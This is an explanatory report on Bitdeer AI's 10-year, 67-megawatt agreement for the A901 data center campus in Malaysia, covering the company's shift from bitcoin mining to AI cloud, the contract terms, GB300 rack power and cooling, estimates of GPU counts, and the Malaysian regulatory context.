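# Bitdeer's 67-megawatt AI data center agreement in Malaysia

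## Bitdeer and the business of renting out AI computing

In October 2026 Bitdeer AI, the AI computing arm of the bitcoin miner Bitdeer, signed a 10-year agreement for A901, a 67-megawatt (MW) data center campus in Malaysia designed for Nvidia's GB300 systems. The company says the agreement raised its secured AI cloud capacity from 206.5 MW to 273.5 MW across Malaysia, Norway and the United States. Secured capacity means the capacity it owns or holds under contract for renting out AI computing.

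Bitdeer AI had reached the lower figure, 206.5 MW, only weeks earlier. It did so in mid-September by securing a 65.1 MW data center on its existing Malaysian campus, according to The Datatech Times' *Bitdeer AI adds 65MW Johor facility as AI cloud pipeline tops $7bn* (2026). Together the two Malaysian additions come to 132.1 MW, nearly half of the new total. Bitdeer still earns most of its revenue from bitcoin.

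### Bitdeer's origin and lines of business

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger. The winner receives newly issued coins. Bitdeer's founder, Jihan Wu, was an investment analyst with a degree in economics and psychology when he came across bitcoin. In mid-2011 he raised enough money to buy 900 bitcoin, according to *Our Heritage*, a history on Bitdeer's website. He then invested in mining startups and used the profits to co-found Bitmain, a maker of mining chips and machines, in 2013. By 2018 Bitmain held 75% of its market, according to an estimate that Bitdeer quotes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

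Bitdeer started in 2021 as a spin-off from Bitmain, according to Fortune's *Bitdeer*. Wu left Bitmain in January of that year and is now Bitdeer's chairman and chief executive. The group is headquartered in Singapore and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It went public on Nasdaq by merging with Blue Safari Group Acquisition Corp., a listed shell company set up to buy a private business, on April 13, 2023, and its shares began trading the next day. Wu controls a majority of the votes, according to Bitdeer's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that foreign companies file with the US securities regulator. In practice, he can decide how much of the company's money goes into AI.

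Most of Bitdeer's business lines grew out of bitcoin mining. The company mines for itself, and in March 2026 it accounted for about 7% of the bitcoin network's computing power, according to Fortune. It also designs and sells SEALMINER mining machines, sells mining power to customers without their own machines, and hosts customer-owned machines. Its newer lines are AI cloud, in which it rents out computing on AI chips it installs and runs, and colocation, in which it rents out powered and cooled space for customers' own equipment.

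AI cloud services supplied a small share of Bitdeer's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The company took in $320.7 million that quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens* (2026). Mining for its own account brought in $217.5 million, and co-mining, which appears to cover Bitdeer machines at sites that other companies operate, brought in $59.9 million. AI cloud brought in $20.4 million, about 6% of the total and eleven times the $1.8 million of a year earlier.

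### Why bitcoin miners moved into AI

A miner's income depends on the price of bitcoin, the number of coins the network pays out and the miner's share of the network's computing power. Its main cost, electricity, does not depend on any of these. In April 2024 the network's scheduled "halving" cut the payment for each block from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin, so a miner with an unchanged share of the network earned half as many coins for the same power bill. New price highs in late 2024 and 2025 partly offset this, but the price then fell by more than 50% between October 2025 and February 2026. A miner also earns less when other miners add machines, because its share of the network shrinks.

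Bitdeer's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 23.4% to 3.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, even though revenue rose 89%. Market conditions account for only part of the drop. Bitdeer attributed it to the electricity and depreciation costs of expanding its own mining, and to staffing and hosting costs for co-mining.

Miners already had the large grid connections, land and permits that AI data centers need, all of which can take years to obtain. In a January press release, Bitdeer (2026) said it "currently manages" about 3 gigawatts (3,000 MW) of power capacity across the United States, Norway, Bhutan and Canada. But in its annual report, 1,259.5 MW of the 3,003.5 MW it counted as of March 31, 2026 was still in the pipeline, which left 1,744 MW outside the pipeline.

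Turning a mine into an AI data center also takes far more than swapping the machines. According to Bitdeer's annual report, AI equipment uses more power per unit of floor space and needs advanced cooling and better network connections. A miner can slow or pause its machines when power runs short and lose only the coins it would have earned, but AI customers typically require guaranteed uptime, and an outage can expose the provider to contractual penalties. AI sites also cost a great deal up front and may take longer to pay back.

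In January 2026, Bitdeer reported full conversions of two former mining sites, 13 MW in Washington State and 37 MW in Tennessee, and construction of AI data centers in Clarington, Ohio (570 MW) and Tydal, Norway (175 MW).

Other miners have gone further. Core Scientific, an American company, earned $215.4 million from colocation in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the previous quarter, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). Core Scientific plans to stop mining for itself by the end of 2026, EconoTimes reported. Bitdeer is instead expanding both businesses. In September 2026, the mining machines at its own sites had more than twice the computing power of a year earlier.

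At A901, Bitdeer AI is buying space, power and cooling from another operator, and Malaysia was not on the list of countries behind Bitdeer's 3 gigawatts. The usual explanation for miners moving into AI, that they own the power and need a better use for it, therefore fits the sites in Tennessee and Washington well but does not explain A901. The company brings to Malaysia its experience in running AI chips and finding customers for them, which is a much younger business than its mining.

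### What providers rent out and how they measure it

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that perform very large numbers of calculations in parallel, which suits them to training and running AI models. Bitdeer AI had 4,328 GPUs installed at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitdeer's AI Cloud Backlog Reaches $2.9 Billion as GPU Run Rate Holds* (2026).

GPUs sit in racks, the tall metal cabinets that hold a data center's servers, power supplies and cabling. In older designs, a rack simply held separate machines, but Nvidia now sells whole racks that work as a single system. A901 is engineered for one of these, the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that links 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

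Data center operators usually state the size of a site in megawatts rather than in floor area or number of chips, because the power supply limits how much equipment the site can run. A megawatt is a million watts and measures how fast a site can use electricity. A 67 MW site running at full load for one hour consumes 67 megawatt-hours. Bitdeer's projects range from 9.5 MW at A102, a smaller Malaysian facility, to the 570 MW planned in Clarington.

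A data center's capacity in megawatts can be counted in two ways. IT megawatts cover only the power available to the computing equipment, while gross megawatts also include cooling, lighting and electrical losses. In January, Bitdeer described Tydal as a 175 MW facility, but the lease a customer has since signed there covers 121 MW of "critical IT capacity", according to Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Bitdeer. Overhead probably accounts for much of the 54 MW gap, though some of it may be spare capacity. Megawatt figures from two announcements are comparable only if both use the same count.

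The two services also bring in very different revenue per megawatt. Bitdeer's annual report defines colocation as providing "physical space, power and cooling" in which customers install and operate their own equipment. The Tydal lease is an example. Core Scientific's quarterly colocation revenue, annualized and divided by the 485 MW it was billing customers for, comes to about $1.8 million per megawatt.

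An AI cloud provider buys GPUs, installs them and rents them out. At the end of September 2026, customers were using 95% of Bitdeer AI's GPUs, and current orders were worth about $86 million a year, or roughly $2.40 an hour for each GPU in use. The best example for estimating revenue per megawatt is a contract that Bitdeer (2026) announced in August. A customer committed to about half of A102 for five years, with expected revenue of about $400 million. If half of A102 means 4.75 MW, this is about $17 million per megawatt per year, more than nine times Core Scientific's figure.

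The cloud provider does not keep that difference as profit, because it has to buy the GPUs, which are expensive and lose value as newer ones appear. It also risks losing customers before it recovers the cost of the chips. In colocation, the tenant bears both the cost and the risk.

At A901, Bitdeer AI buys a service much like colocation from the site's operator and plans to sell AI cloud to its own customers from there. In an earlier press release, issued in June about an industry award, Bitdeer (2026) promoted its cloud by saying that it owned and operated its data centers, so customers did not have to pay an outside host's profit margin. That selling point does not apply at A901, where Bitdeer AI will have to cover an outside host's charges from what its customers pay.

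### Bitdeer AI from 2023 to the 350 MW target

Bitdeer says it has offered AI cloud services since 2023. It started by renting out computing on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. Customers can rent whole physical servers ("bare metal") or virtual machines, which are software-defined shares of a server that they can add and drop quickly. Bitdeer later added AI Studio, a set of tools for building, training and deploying models, and then AI Agent Builder, which companies can use to set up AI agents to automate their work. Nvidia lists Bitdeer AI as a preferred cloud partner.

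The business was tiny for its first two years. In September 2025, customers were renting 501 of its 584 GPUs, and its annualized revenue was $8 million, according to the financial news service TheFly. Bitdeer expected to have 1,160 GPUs by the end of the year.

The increase came from Malaysia. In December 2025 Bitdeer AI installed eight GB200 NVL72 systems there and began trying them out with potential customers, according to *Bitdeer December Mining Up 339% to 636 BTC, 55.2 EH/s*, a summary of the company's monthly update. The GB200 NVL72 is the direct predecessor of the GB300 rack and also holds 72 GPUs, so eight racks hold 576, which accounts for the full increase from 584 to 1,160.

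On January 14, 2026, Bitdeer announced the launch of the Malaysian systems and presented it as a new stage in its plans. The launch involved only eight cabinets, but it roughly doubled the number of GPUs Bitdeer AI had available to rent. It also gave the company experience with liquid-cooled, rack-sized systems of the kind planned for A901. In the same announcement, Bitdeer said it was already planning for the GB300.

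The fleet then grew to 4,328 GPUs by the end of August and stayed there through September. Annualized revenue rose over the year from $8 million to about $86 million. The third-quarter accounts support the later figure, since revenue of $20.4 million a quarter is about $82 million a year.

On August 19, 2026, Bitdeer set a target of up to 350 MW of AI cloud data center capacity by the first quarter of 2028. It planned to pay for the expansion with customer prepayments, operating cash flow and loans secured by signed contracts. The 9.5 MW A102 site, among the first to have a customer, makes up less than 3% of the target. Bitdeer did not expect revenue from the A102 contract before the first quarter of 2027. The deals then under discussion came to about 24.5 MW, or 7% of the target, which The Energy Mag's *Bitdeer Secures $400M Malaysia AI Contract, Targets 350 MW by 2028* called "a fraction"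 of what the company was aiming for.

Bitdeer AI's 350 MW target is for capacity *delivered* by early 2028. After the A901 agreement, the company counted 273.5 MW as secured, or 78% of the target, but this overstates its progress because secured capacity includes sites that are still unfinished.

Bitdeer's August announcement is also inconsistent about whether data centers or customers come first. In the main text, the company wrote that it develops data center capacity "consistent with contracted demand". In the legal notice at the end, it wrote that it develops that capacity "ahead of demand" and holds back only the spending on GPUs and related equipment until customers sign. The second version fits the numbers better, because when Bitdeer announced the 350 MW target, it described A102 as one of the first sites with any contracted capacity, and only about half of A102 had a buyer. Under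 such a policy, the company takes on the cost of a site early and defers the larger cost of the chips, so it can make an agreement like the one for A901 well before any customer has agreed to use the campus.

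## The October 2026 agreement for the A901 campus

Bitdeer AI buys space, power and cooling at A901 under a data center services agreement. Bitdeer laid out the main terms in its own marketing, a paid article on the financial website ZeroHedge. It does not appear to have published the contract.

The agreement runs for 10 years and specifies a GB300 design. It schedules delivery of the capacity to begin in the first quarter of 2027 and reach the full 67 MW in the second. Bitdeer calls the site its third hub in Malaysia, after Cyberjaya and Johor.

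An October 2026 signing leaves less than six months before the end of the first quarter of 2027, and a data center of this size usually takes well over a year to build. The operator had therefore probably started work on A901 long before Bitdeer AI signed. Joining a project late lets Bitdeer AI get capacity much sooner than building its own data center, as it is doing in Ohio, but it probably also had less influence over the design.

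### What each side has to do

Under a typical agreement of this kind, the operator supplies grid electricity and backup power, cools the equipment and guards the building. It also guarantees a level of availability, such as 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. An operator that misses the guarantee usually owes the customer a credit against the monthly fee.

That credit may not cover Bitdeer AI's losses. Bitdeer AI will make its own commitments to the companies that rent its GPUs, and a power failure at A901 would break those as well as the operator's commitments to Bitdeer AI. If the operator's credits are based on the fee for the space while Bitdeer AI's penalties are based on the much higher price of computing, Bitdeer AI will have to pay the difference.

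The customer supplies the servers and the network that connects them. It normally pays a monthly fee based on the power it has reserved, plus the cost of the electricity it uses. Many contracts are "take or pay", meaning the customer owes the full fee even if it leaves part of the space empty. The operator wants this because it has spent most of its money before the customer moves in.

A GB300 NVL72 rack uses more than ten times as much power as an ordinary server rack, so the operator has to supply heavier electrical equipment and pipes that carry liquid coolant to the racks. A hall with this equipment is more useful to an AI company than an ordinary one, and refitting an older building to match it would be expensive.

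The hall is engineered for the GB300 but does not come with the GPUs. In its October 19 operating update, Bitdeer said it had procured more than 100 GPU racks at market prices, according to EconoTimes. That is far fewer than a 67 MW campus could run, and some or all of the racks may be for other sites.

### From delivery to working GPUs

Bitdeer uses several milestones for its Malaysian sites. "Energization" is when a data center first receives operating power. "Ready for service" normally means that the operator has tested the power and cooling and the customer can start installing equipment. "Go-live" comes later, when the equipment is running. For A901, Bitdeer uses the term "delivery", which most likely means that the operator hands over space that is ready for service.

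For comparison, these steps are scheduled about three months apart at A201, a 21.7 MW data center in Johor Bahru. EconoTimes reported that Bitdeer lists January 2027 as the ready-for-service date and April 2027 as the target for installing all the equipment and going live.

If A901 follows the same pattern, the last of its capacity would go live between July and September 2027. It could take longer, since A901 is three times the size of A201 and Bitdeer AI will be filling both at about the same time. The company's first liquid-cooled deployment in Malaysia had eight racks. A third site, the 9.5 MW A102, is also due to receive power in the first quarter of 2027, according to w.media's *Bitdeer AI expects US$ 800 million revenue from Johor data center* (2026). The three sites total 98.2 MW.

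Bitdeer AI may also pay for several months between delivery and go-live, before a hall earns any revenue, because operators commonly start charging when they hand over the space. It can shorten this period by having racks, network equipment and customers ready by the handover.

### What Bitdeer has not disclosed

Bitdeer does not appear to have said who owns or operates A901, what it will pay, whether it can renew or leave early, or whether it must pay for capacity it does not use. It disclosed more in August about the lease at Tydal in Norway, where it is the landlord. w.media's *Bitdeer signs US$ 4.7 billion lease agreement for AI data center* (2026) reports that the tenant is Volta Tydal AS and that the 16-year lease is expected to bring in about $4.7 billion in revenue. The tenant can extend the lease once, for eight years, which would raise the total to about $8 billion. Bitdeer's law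 firm, Lowenstein Sandler, said that the Tydal site would support "a leading AI lab" but did not name the lab.

One likely reason for the difference is that the Tydal figure is revenue, while the A901 figure would be a cost. A901's operator may also have asked for confidentiality because other customers could use the price in their own negotiations.

The Tydal lease allows a rough estimate of the missing fee. Its $4.7 billion over 16 years averages about $2.4 million a year for each of the site's 121 MW, and the extension averages about $3.4 million. Both totals fit a price that starts at about $1.9 million per megawatt and rises by 3% a year.

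At that starting price, A901 would cost Bitdeer AI about $130 million a year, or $32 million a quarter, once it had all 67 MW. With the same yearly increases, the total over 10 years would be about $1.5 billion. The whole AI cloud business took in $20.4 million in the third quarter of 2026. The actual fee could be quite different, because construction and labor costs in Malaysia differ from those in Norway and the two contracts may divide running costs differently. But even at two-thirds of the Tydal price, the quarterly charge would slightly exceed the AI cloud business's third-quarter revenue.

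How serious that is depends on the exit terms. If Bitdeer AI can give up unused capacity cheaply, the A901 contract is much like an option on future growth. If it has to pay for all 67 MW for 10 years, the contract is more like a debt. Wholesale data center contracts are usually closer to a debt, because the operator's lenders want predictable income. A provider with such a contract can delay buying GPUs when demand is weak, but it still has to pay the rent on time.

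The missing renewal terms matter if the site does well. A customer without a right to renew could have to move thousands of GPUs at the end of the contract or accept whatever price the operator asks. The Tydal tenant has an eight-year option that protects it against this. But ten years is long compared with the five-year contracts that Bitdeer AI has announced with its own customers, so the need to find a second round of customers will arise well before renewal.

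Some of the missing figures may appear in Bitdeer's accounts. If the contract gives Bitdeer AI control over a specific part of the campus, it generally counts as a lease under accounting rules, even if it isn't called one. Companies have to report significant leases that they have signed but that have not yet started, and A901 would be one of these at the end of 2026. But the accounts may combine it with other sites.

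### Why A901 is the "third" hub

The "third" in descriptions of A901 refers to Bitdeer AI's hubs in Malaysia, locations that can each hold several facilities, not to individual data centers. The company had already announced at least three other data centers in the country: A102, A201 and A202, the 65.1 MW facility it added in September. Its hubs include Cyberjaya, a planned technology town south of Kuala Lumpur, and Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. The Datatech Times described A202 as an addition to Bitdeer AI's existing Johor campus, so it raised the number of facilities without adding a hub.

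The facility names seem to follow the same division. A201 and A202 are both in Johor, and A103, which Bitdeer AI announced just after A901, is in Cyberjaya. If the first digit stands for the hub, A102 should also be in Cyberjaya, but w.media placed it in Johor. That location may be wrong, because Bitdeer AI must have had some presence in Cyberjaya before A901 for the new campus to count as the third hub, and A102 would be an obvious candidate. The numbering is only a clue, since Bitdeer could have assigned the codes another way.

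Because A901 is in a new hub, Bitdeer AI may have to set up much of the staffing, spare parts and network connections that A202 can share with the facility next door. However, a power failure or planning dispute in Johor would be less likely to affect all of the company's Malaysian capacity.

### The A103 agreement

Within four days of the A901 announcement, Bitdeer AI announced another agreement, this one for A103, a 60 MW facility in Cyberjaya. The two are similar in size but differ in almost every other way.

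| | A901 | A103 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 67 MW | 60 MW |
| Length of agreement | 10 years | 8 years |
| Location | New hub in Malaysia | Cyberjaya |
| Nvidia systems in the design | GB300 NVL72 | Systems including Vera Rubin |
| Expected start | Delivery from the first quarter of 2027, complete in the second | Energization in the first quarter of 2028 |

A103 is due to receive power 15 to 18 months after the announcement, which leaves time for substantial construction. A901 therefore supplies customers who want capacity soon, while A103 reserves capacity for later demand. If each term starts when its site does, the A103 agreement would begin a year after the A901 agreement but end a year before it, in about 2036.

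The later date also explains the different hardware. Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia systems after Blackwell, combines a new central processor, Vera, with a new GPU, Rubin. Nvidia scheduled the first Vera Rubin systems for the second half of 2026. By the time A901 is full, in mid-2027, the GB300 will probably no longer be Nvidia's newest product. Customers may still want it, because older chips can be cheaper to rent and easier to get, but Bitdeer AI will have to compete with providers offering Vera Rubin.

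At A103, Bitdeer AI can wait longer before choosing its equipment. The phrase "systems including Vera Rubin" allows other hardware, and by 2028 the company will know more about what customers want. It might eventually install newer racks at A901 too. If those racks use more power than GB300 racks, the same 67 MW would support fewer of them, and the operator might have to upgrade the cooling.

A103 has little slack in its schedule, however. Bitdeer AI aims to reach 350 MW by the first quarter of 2028. A901 has most of a year to spare, but A103 is expected to receive power in that same quarter, so a delay of a few months would push A103's 60 MW, or 17% of the target, past the deadline.

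### News since October

On November 10, 2026, Bitdeer reported about 332 IT MW of secured capacity with its third-quarter results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). This is close to the total implied by the two October agreements. Adding A103's 60 MW to the 273.5 MW that Bitdeer counted after A901 gives 333.5 MW, and rounding or a small revision could explain the difference. The close match also suggests that A901's 67 MW is IT capacity rather than gross capacity.

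Bitdeer counts capacity as secured once it has signed an agreement for it, so the new total does not show whether work at A901 is on schedule. There appear to have been no public reports of construction progress or a first delivery at the campus by early December 2026. That is not a sign of trouble, since the first delivery is not due until 2027.

Bitdeer's quarterly reports are a likely place for such news. In its second-quarter results, Bitdeer (2026) listed its power sites as of July 31 in a table, with a ready-for-service time, a planned use and a construction update for each. For example, the entry for its 563 MW site in Rockdale, Texas, showed that the company was evaluating a switch from mining to colocation or AI cloud. A similar entry for A901, with a ready-for-service date, would let readers check the schedule before Bitdeer AI reports any revenue from the campus.

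## How many AI chips 67 megawatts can run

Bitdeer does not appear to have said how many GPUs it will install at A901. The best guide is A201, its 21.7 MW site in Johor Bahru, which has room for 128 GB300 racks. At that ratio, 67 MW would run about 395 racks with 28,400 GPUs. Other assumptions give totals from about 26,000 to 36,000 GPUs, depending mostly on how much power the designer allows for each rack.

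### Inside a GB300 rack

Besides its 72 GPUs, a GB300 NVL72 rack holds 36 of Nvidia's Grace central processors (CPUs), general-purpose chips that prepare data and send it to the GPUs. Lenovo describes the layout in the product guide for its version of the rack. Eighteen thin trays each hold four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold switches, which pass data between the GPUs through copper cables at the back. Six or eight power shelves feed a metal bar that runs down the rack and supplies every tray.

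The switches and cables make up NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Large AI models don't fit on a single GPU, so engineers split them across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange partial results. If the connection is slow, the GPUs spend much of their time waiting. According to Nvidia, NVLink carries 130 terabytes per second across the rack. That is about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU, counting both directions. Traffic to other racks uses a separate network, which carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction for each GPU, or about a ninth of its NVLink speed.

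In this design, NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack, so a full A901 would be about 400 separate 72-GPU systems joined by a slower network.

The GPUs in one rack share 20 terabytes of fast memory, and the CPUs have another 17. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up half a terabyte at four bits per parameter. One rack can hold such a model many times over, leaving room for the data that builds up while the model works through long requests. At four-bit precision, the rack performs about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations per second. According to Tom's Hardware, that is 50% more than the GB200 rack that Bitdeer AI launched in Malaysia in January.

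Getting 72 GPUs to work as one also depends on software. SemiAnalysis, which publishes the *ClusterMAX 2.0* rating of AI cloud providers, tested two trays of Bitdeer's GB200 system in Malaysia in April 2026. Its testers could not configure the software that links the trays, so they could not confirm that NVLink was set up properly. They were short of time, and the problem may not have been Bitdeer's fault.

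### Why the rack needs liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Lenovo rates the GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts (kW), with peaks up to 155 kW. Data centers once ran at about 20 kW per rack, according to Nvidia, and fans could remove that much heat. To cool the newest racks with air alone, an operator would have to chill the air below freezing or blow it at nearly gale speed. Liquid is almost 1,000 times as dense as air and carries far more heat for the same volume.

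Coolant absorbs heat as it flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. It then flows to a coolant distribution unit, where it warms a second loop of liquid that carries the heat outside. There, the operator can release the heat through large radiators ("dry coolers"), by evaporating water, or with chillers, which work like refrigerators and use much more electricity.

According to Lenovo, liquid cooling removes 118 kW of heat from a GB300 rack and air removes the other 18 kW, because parts such as the storage drives still rely on fans. Those 18 kW are nearly as much heat as an entire rack used to produce, so a GB300 hall needs a full air-cooling system as well as liquid cooling.

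Malaysia's climate makes the last stage harder. In slides titled *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra*, Nvidia architect Yang (2025) calculated the coolant flow for a GB300 cluster with liquid arriving at 40°C. Malaysian afternoons often reach 32 or 33°C, so the air entering dry coolers is only seven or eight degrees cooler than that liquid. Evaporation is also less effective in humid air. A901 will probably need chillers for at least part of its load, and more power for cooling than a similar site in Norway.

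### What an ordinary hall lacks

Coolant pipes and heavier electrical circuits are only part of what an ordinary air-cooled hall lacks. Vertiv's *AI Reference Design #027* (2025), from a maker of data center equipment, lists what a hall needs for just 16 GB300 racks:

- four coolant distribution units and six large air-cooling units
- three chillers
- four backup power systems, sized so that any three can carry the load
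- 24 support racks of about 10 kW each, in addition to the 16 that hold GPUs.

The whole design supplies 2.5 MW of computing equipment. A901 would need the equivalent of about 27 copies.

Changing the hardware partway through a refit can disrupt the project. In August, Bitdeer said it had cleared out the mining data center at its 13 MW site in Wenatchee, Washington, and was receiving core equipment for the AI data center. But it planned to change the design to suit Nvidia's latest GPUs and no longer gave a completion date. It had also fully redesigned its Tennessee project because customers wanted larger deployments.

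An operator that doesn't want to install liquid cooling can still offer Blackwell Ultra GPUs by using Nvidia's DGX B300, an air-cooled server with eight GPUs that uses about 14.5 kW. Four of these servers fit in a standard rack and draw about 56 kW, according to Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. Many older data halls can't cool a rack that draws that much power.

The B300 server uses about 1.8 kW per GPU, and the GB300 rack uses about 1.9 kW per GPU, so liquid cooling does not increase the number of GPUs each IT megawatt can run. Liquid cooling lets 72 GPUs share NVLink instead of eight, reduces the floor space the equipment needs, and can lower the electricity the building uses for cooling.

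### From megawatts to GPUs

Bitdeer says A201 has 21.7 MW of IT capacity and is planned for 128 GB300 systems, each a rack of 72 GPUs. That is about 170 kW per system. At the same ratio, 67 MW supports 395 systems, or 28,440 GPUs.

If each rack instead drew Lenovo's rated power of 135 kW, 67 MW would run 496 racks with 35,712 GPUs, about a quarter more. The power budget in Yang's slides accounts for nearly all of the difference. It covers a cluster of exactly 128 GB300 racks, with 19.2 MW for the GPU racks at peak load and 2 MW for 130 support racks. The total of 21.2 MW is only half a megawatt below A201's capacity.

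A201 therefore allows about 35 kW per rack beyond the rated 135 kW. Roughly 15 kW of this covers peaks in demand, 16 kW runs the rack's share of the network, storage and management equipment, and 4 kW is spare. A cluster cannot work without this support equipment, so dividing a site's capacity by the rated power of a GPU rack always overstates the number of GPUs.

| Power per GB300 rack | What the figure covers | Racks in 67 MW | GPUs |
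|---|---|---|---|
| 135 kW | GPU rack at rated power (Lenovo) | 496 | 35,712 |
| 155 kW | GPU rack at peak power (Lenovo) | 432 | 31,104 |
| 157 kW | GPU rack and its share of support racks (Vertiv) | 426 | 30,672 |
| 166 kW | GPU rack at peak power and its share of support racks (Yang) | 404 | 29,088 |
| 170 kW | Planned capacity of A201 (Bitdeer) | 395 | 28,440 |

Bitdeer may be planning its sites in 21.7 MW blocks, the size of A201. A202, the Johor facility it added in September, has 65.1 MW, exactly three times as much. If A901 also uses three of these 128-rack blocks, it would have 384 racks and 27,648 GPUs, with 1.9 MW left over.

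These estimates treat the 67 MW as IT capacity, which fits the total Bitdeer reported in November. If it were gross capacity, it would run fewer GPUs. The first two phases at Tydal in Norway have 133 MW of gross capacity and 121 MW of IT capacity, so overhead takes about 9%. (Tydal's 175 MW total also includes a third phase.) The same overhead at A901 would leave 61 MW, enough for about 25,800 GPUs, and Malaysia's heat could reduce that further.

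The number could also be higher, because operators reserve more power than the racks normally use. When GPUs train a model together, they perform the same steps at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together, and the hall must be able to supply the peaks. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power shelves with built-in capacitors that charge when demand dips and discharge when it rises. They store only 65 joules per GPU, enough to run the rack for about a thirtieth of a second, but the swings are very quick. In a test during language model training, the new shelves cut the peak draw from the grid by 30%.

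Nvidia also offers software that shifts unused power from one group of racks to another. Nvidia says this lets an operator with a suitable building fit up to 40% more GPUs within the same site power. Added to A201's ratio, that would bring A901 to almost 40,000 GPUs. But the full gain requires a cooling system designed for coolant at 45°C, and training leaves less unused power to shift than inference, the work of running a finished model. Bitdeer AI would probably also need the operator's consent, since it doesn't control the building. The operator had probably started work before Bitdeer AI signed, so 28,400 is a more realistic figure.

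### What a campus of this size can do

A full A901 would have six to seven times the 4,328 GPUs that Bitdeer AI had at the end of September 2026. At A201's ratio of GPUs to megawatts, that fleet would need about 10 MW.

Bitdeer has little experience with this rack. In its operating update for May, Bitdeer (2026) reported putting its first two GB300 systems into production. A901 would need almost 200 times that number. The "more than 100" racks that Bitdeer had procured by October may not be enough even for A201, which needs 128. A deployment the size of A901 also calls for many spare parts. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2% of the order, or about 140 GPU trays for 395 racks.

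A901 would still be much smaller than the largest AI sites. Yang's slides describe Blackwell as a platform for data centers with more than 100,000 GPUs. At A201's power per GPU, a site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 235 MW, three and a half times A901's capacity.

A cluster of 28,400 GPUs could still train a model about the size of Meta's largest open model of 2024 in about a week. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per parameter for every token, or piece of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Tom's Hardware gives the GB300 rack's training speed as 0.36 exaflops at eight-bit precision, and the one-week estimate assumes that 395 racks achieve 40% of that in practice. Nvidia lists twice the Tom's Hardware figure for eight-bit work, so the estimate may be cautious.

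That calculation assumes one customer rents the whole campus and a single network connects all the racks. The largest cluster in Yang's power budget has 128 racks. The GB200 edition of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows for larger clusters, but they need a larger network. If Bitdeer AI divides A901 among several customers, each could still train a medium-sized model or adapt an existing one.

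Inference is easier than training to divide among racks. One rack can hold a large model and answer requests mostly on its own, so a customer can start with a few racks and add more. A failed rack interrupts only part of the service, whereas one failure in a large training run can halt thousands of GPUs. Nvidia promotes the GB300 mainly for "reasoning" models, which need a lot of computing for each request because they generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer.

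Nvidia advertises a 50-fold increase in output over its Hopper GPUs for this kind of work. It gets that number by multiplying a tenfold increase in how fast each user receives text by a fivefold increase in how much text each megawatt produces. For a site limited to 67 MW, the fivefold gain is the better guide to how much Bitdeer AI can sell. That gain is a projection, and some of it comes from comparing GB300s running at four-bit precision with Hopper GPUs running at eight-bit.

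### GB300 and Vera Rubin in late 2026

CoreWeave, an American AI cloud provider, deployed the first GB300 racks in July 2025, and Nvidia now lists the system as available. Its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is due in the second half of 2026 and also has 72 GPUs per rack.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 |
| Rated power | 135 kW | 227 kW at the highest setting |
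| Cooling | About 90% liquid, 10% air | Entirely liquid |
| Racks in 67 MW, before support equipment | 496 | 295 |

A Vera Rubin rack needs about 1.7 times as much power as a GB300 rack, so it has to do 1.7 times as much work to match the GB300's output per megawatt. At its developer conference in March 2025, Nvidia said the Vera Rubin rack, which then had a different name, would deliver 3.3 times the GB300's performance. If it does, A901 would have nearly twice as much computing power with Vera Rubin racks as with GB300 racks, using 40% fewer GPUs.

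Cooling is the other big change. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the Rubin generation as the first with no fans, and its coolant can enter at up to 45°C, five degrees above the 40°C in Yang's slides. The difference would be especially useful in Malaysia. On a 33°C afternoon, it would increase the margin for dry coolers from seven degrees to 12, so the operator would need its chillers less often.

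Bitdeer AI may have chosen the GB300 for A901 because it can get those racks in time. It put its first GB300s into production about 10 months after CoreWeave received the first ones. With a similar delay, its first Vera Rubin racks would be running between about May and October 2027. The operator is due to deliver the last of A901's capacity by the end of June 2027, so waiting for Vera Rubin could leave Bitdeer AI paying for empty space.

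## Power, approvals and chip export rules in Malaysia

The rule that matters most for A901 appeared about a month after Bitdeer AI signed the agreement. Since November 19, 2026, anyone sending Nvidia's advanced chips to Malaysia has needed a US government license, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. Bitdeer is headquartered in Singapore. Malaysia has also become stricter about data centers' power and water use, though those limits probably affect later projects more than A901.

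### Why data centers cluster in Malaysia

Malaysia had 1,039 MW of data centers under construction in mid-2026, the most in Southeast Asia and more than a fifth of the Asia-Pacific total. Foo (2026) summarizes these figures from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield in *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026*. Johor accounted for 602 MW of this capacity, nearly double the amount six months earlier, and had another 1,110 MW in operation.

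Much of this growth began when Singapore, the region's older data center hub, paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because a decade of building had strained its land, water and electricity. Johor gained about $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba invested there. Malaysia also offered cheaper land and affordable power.

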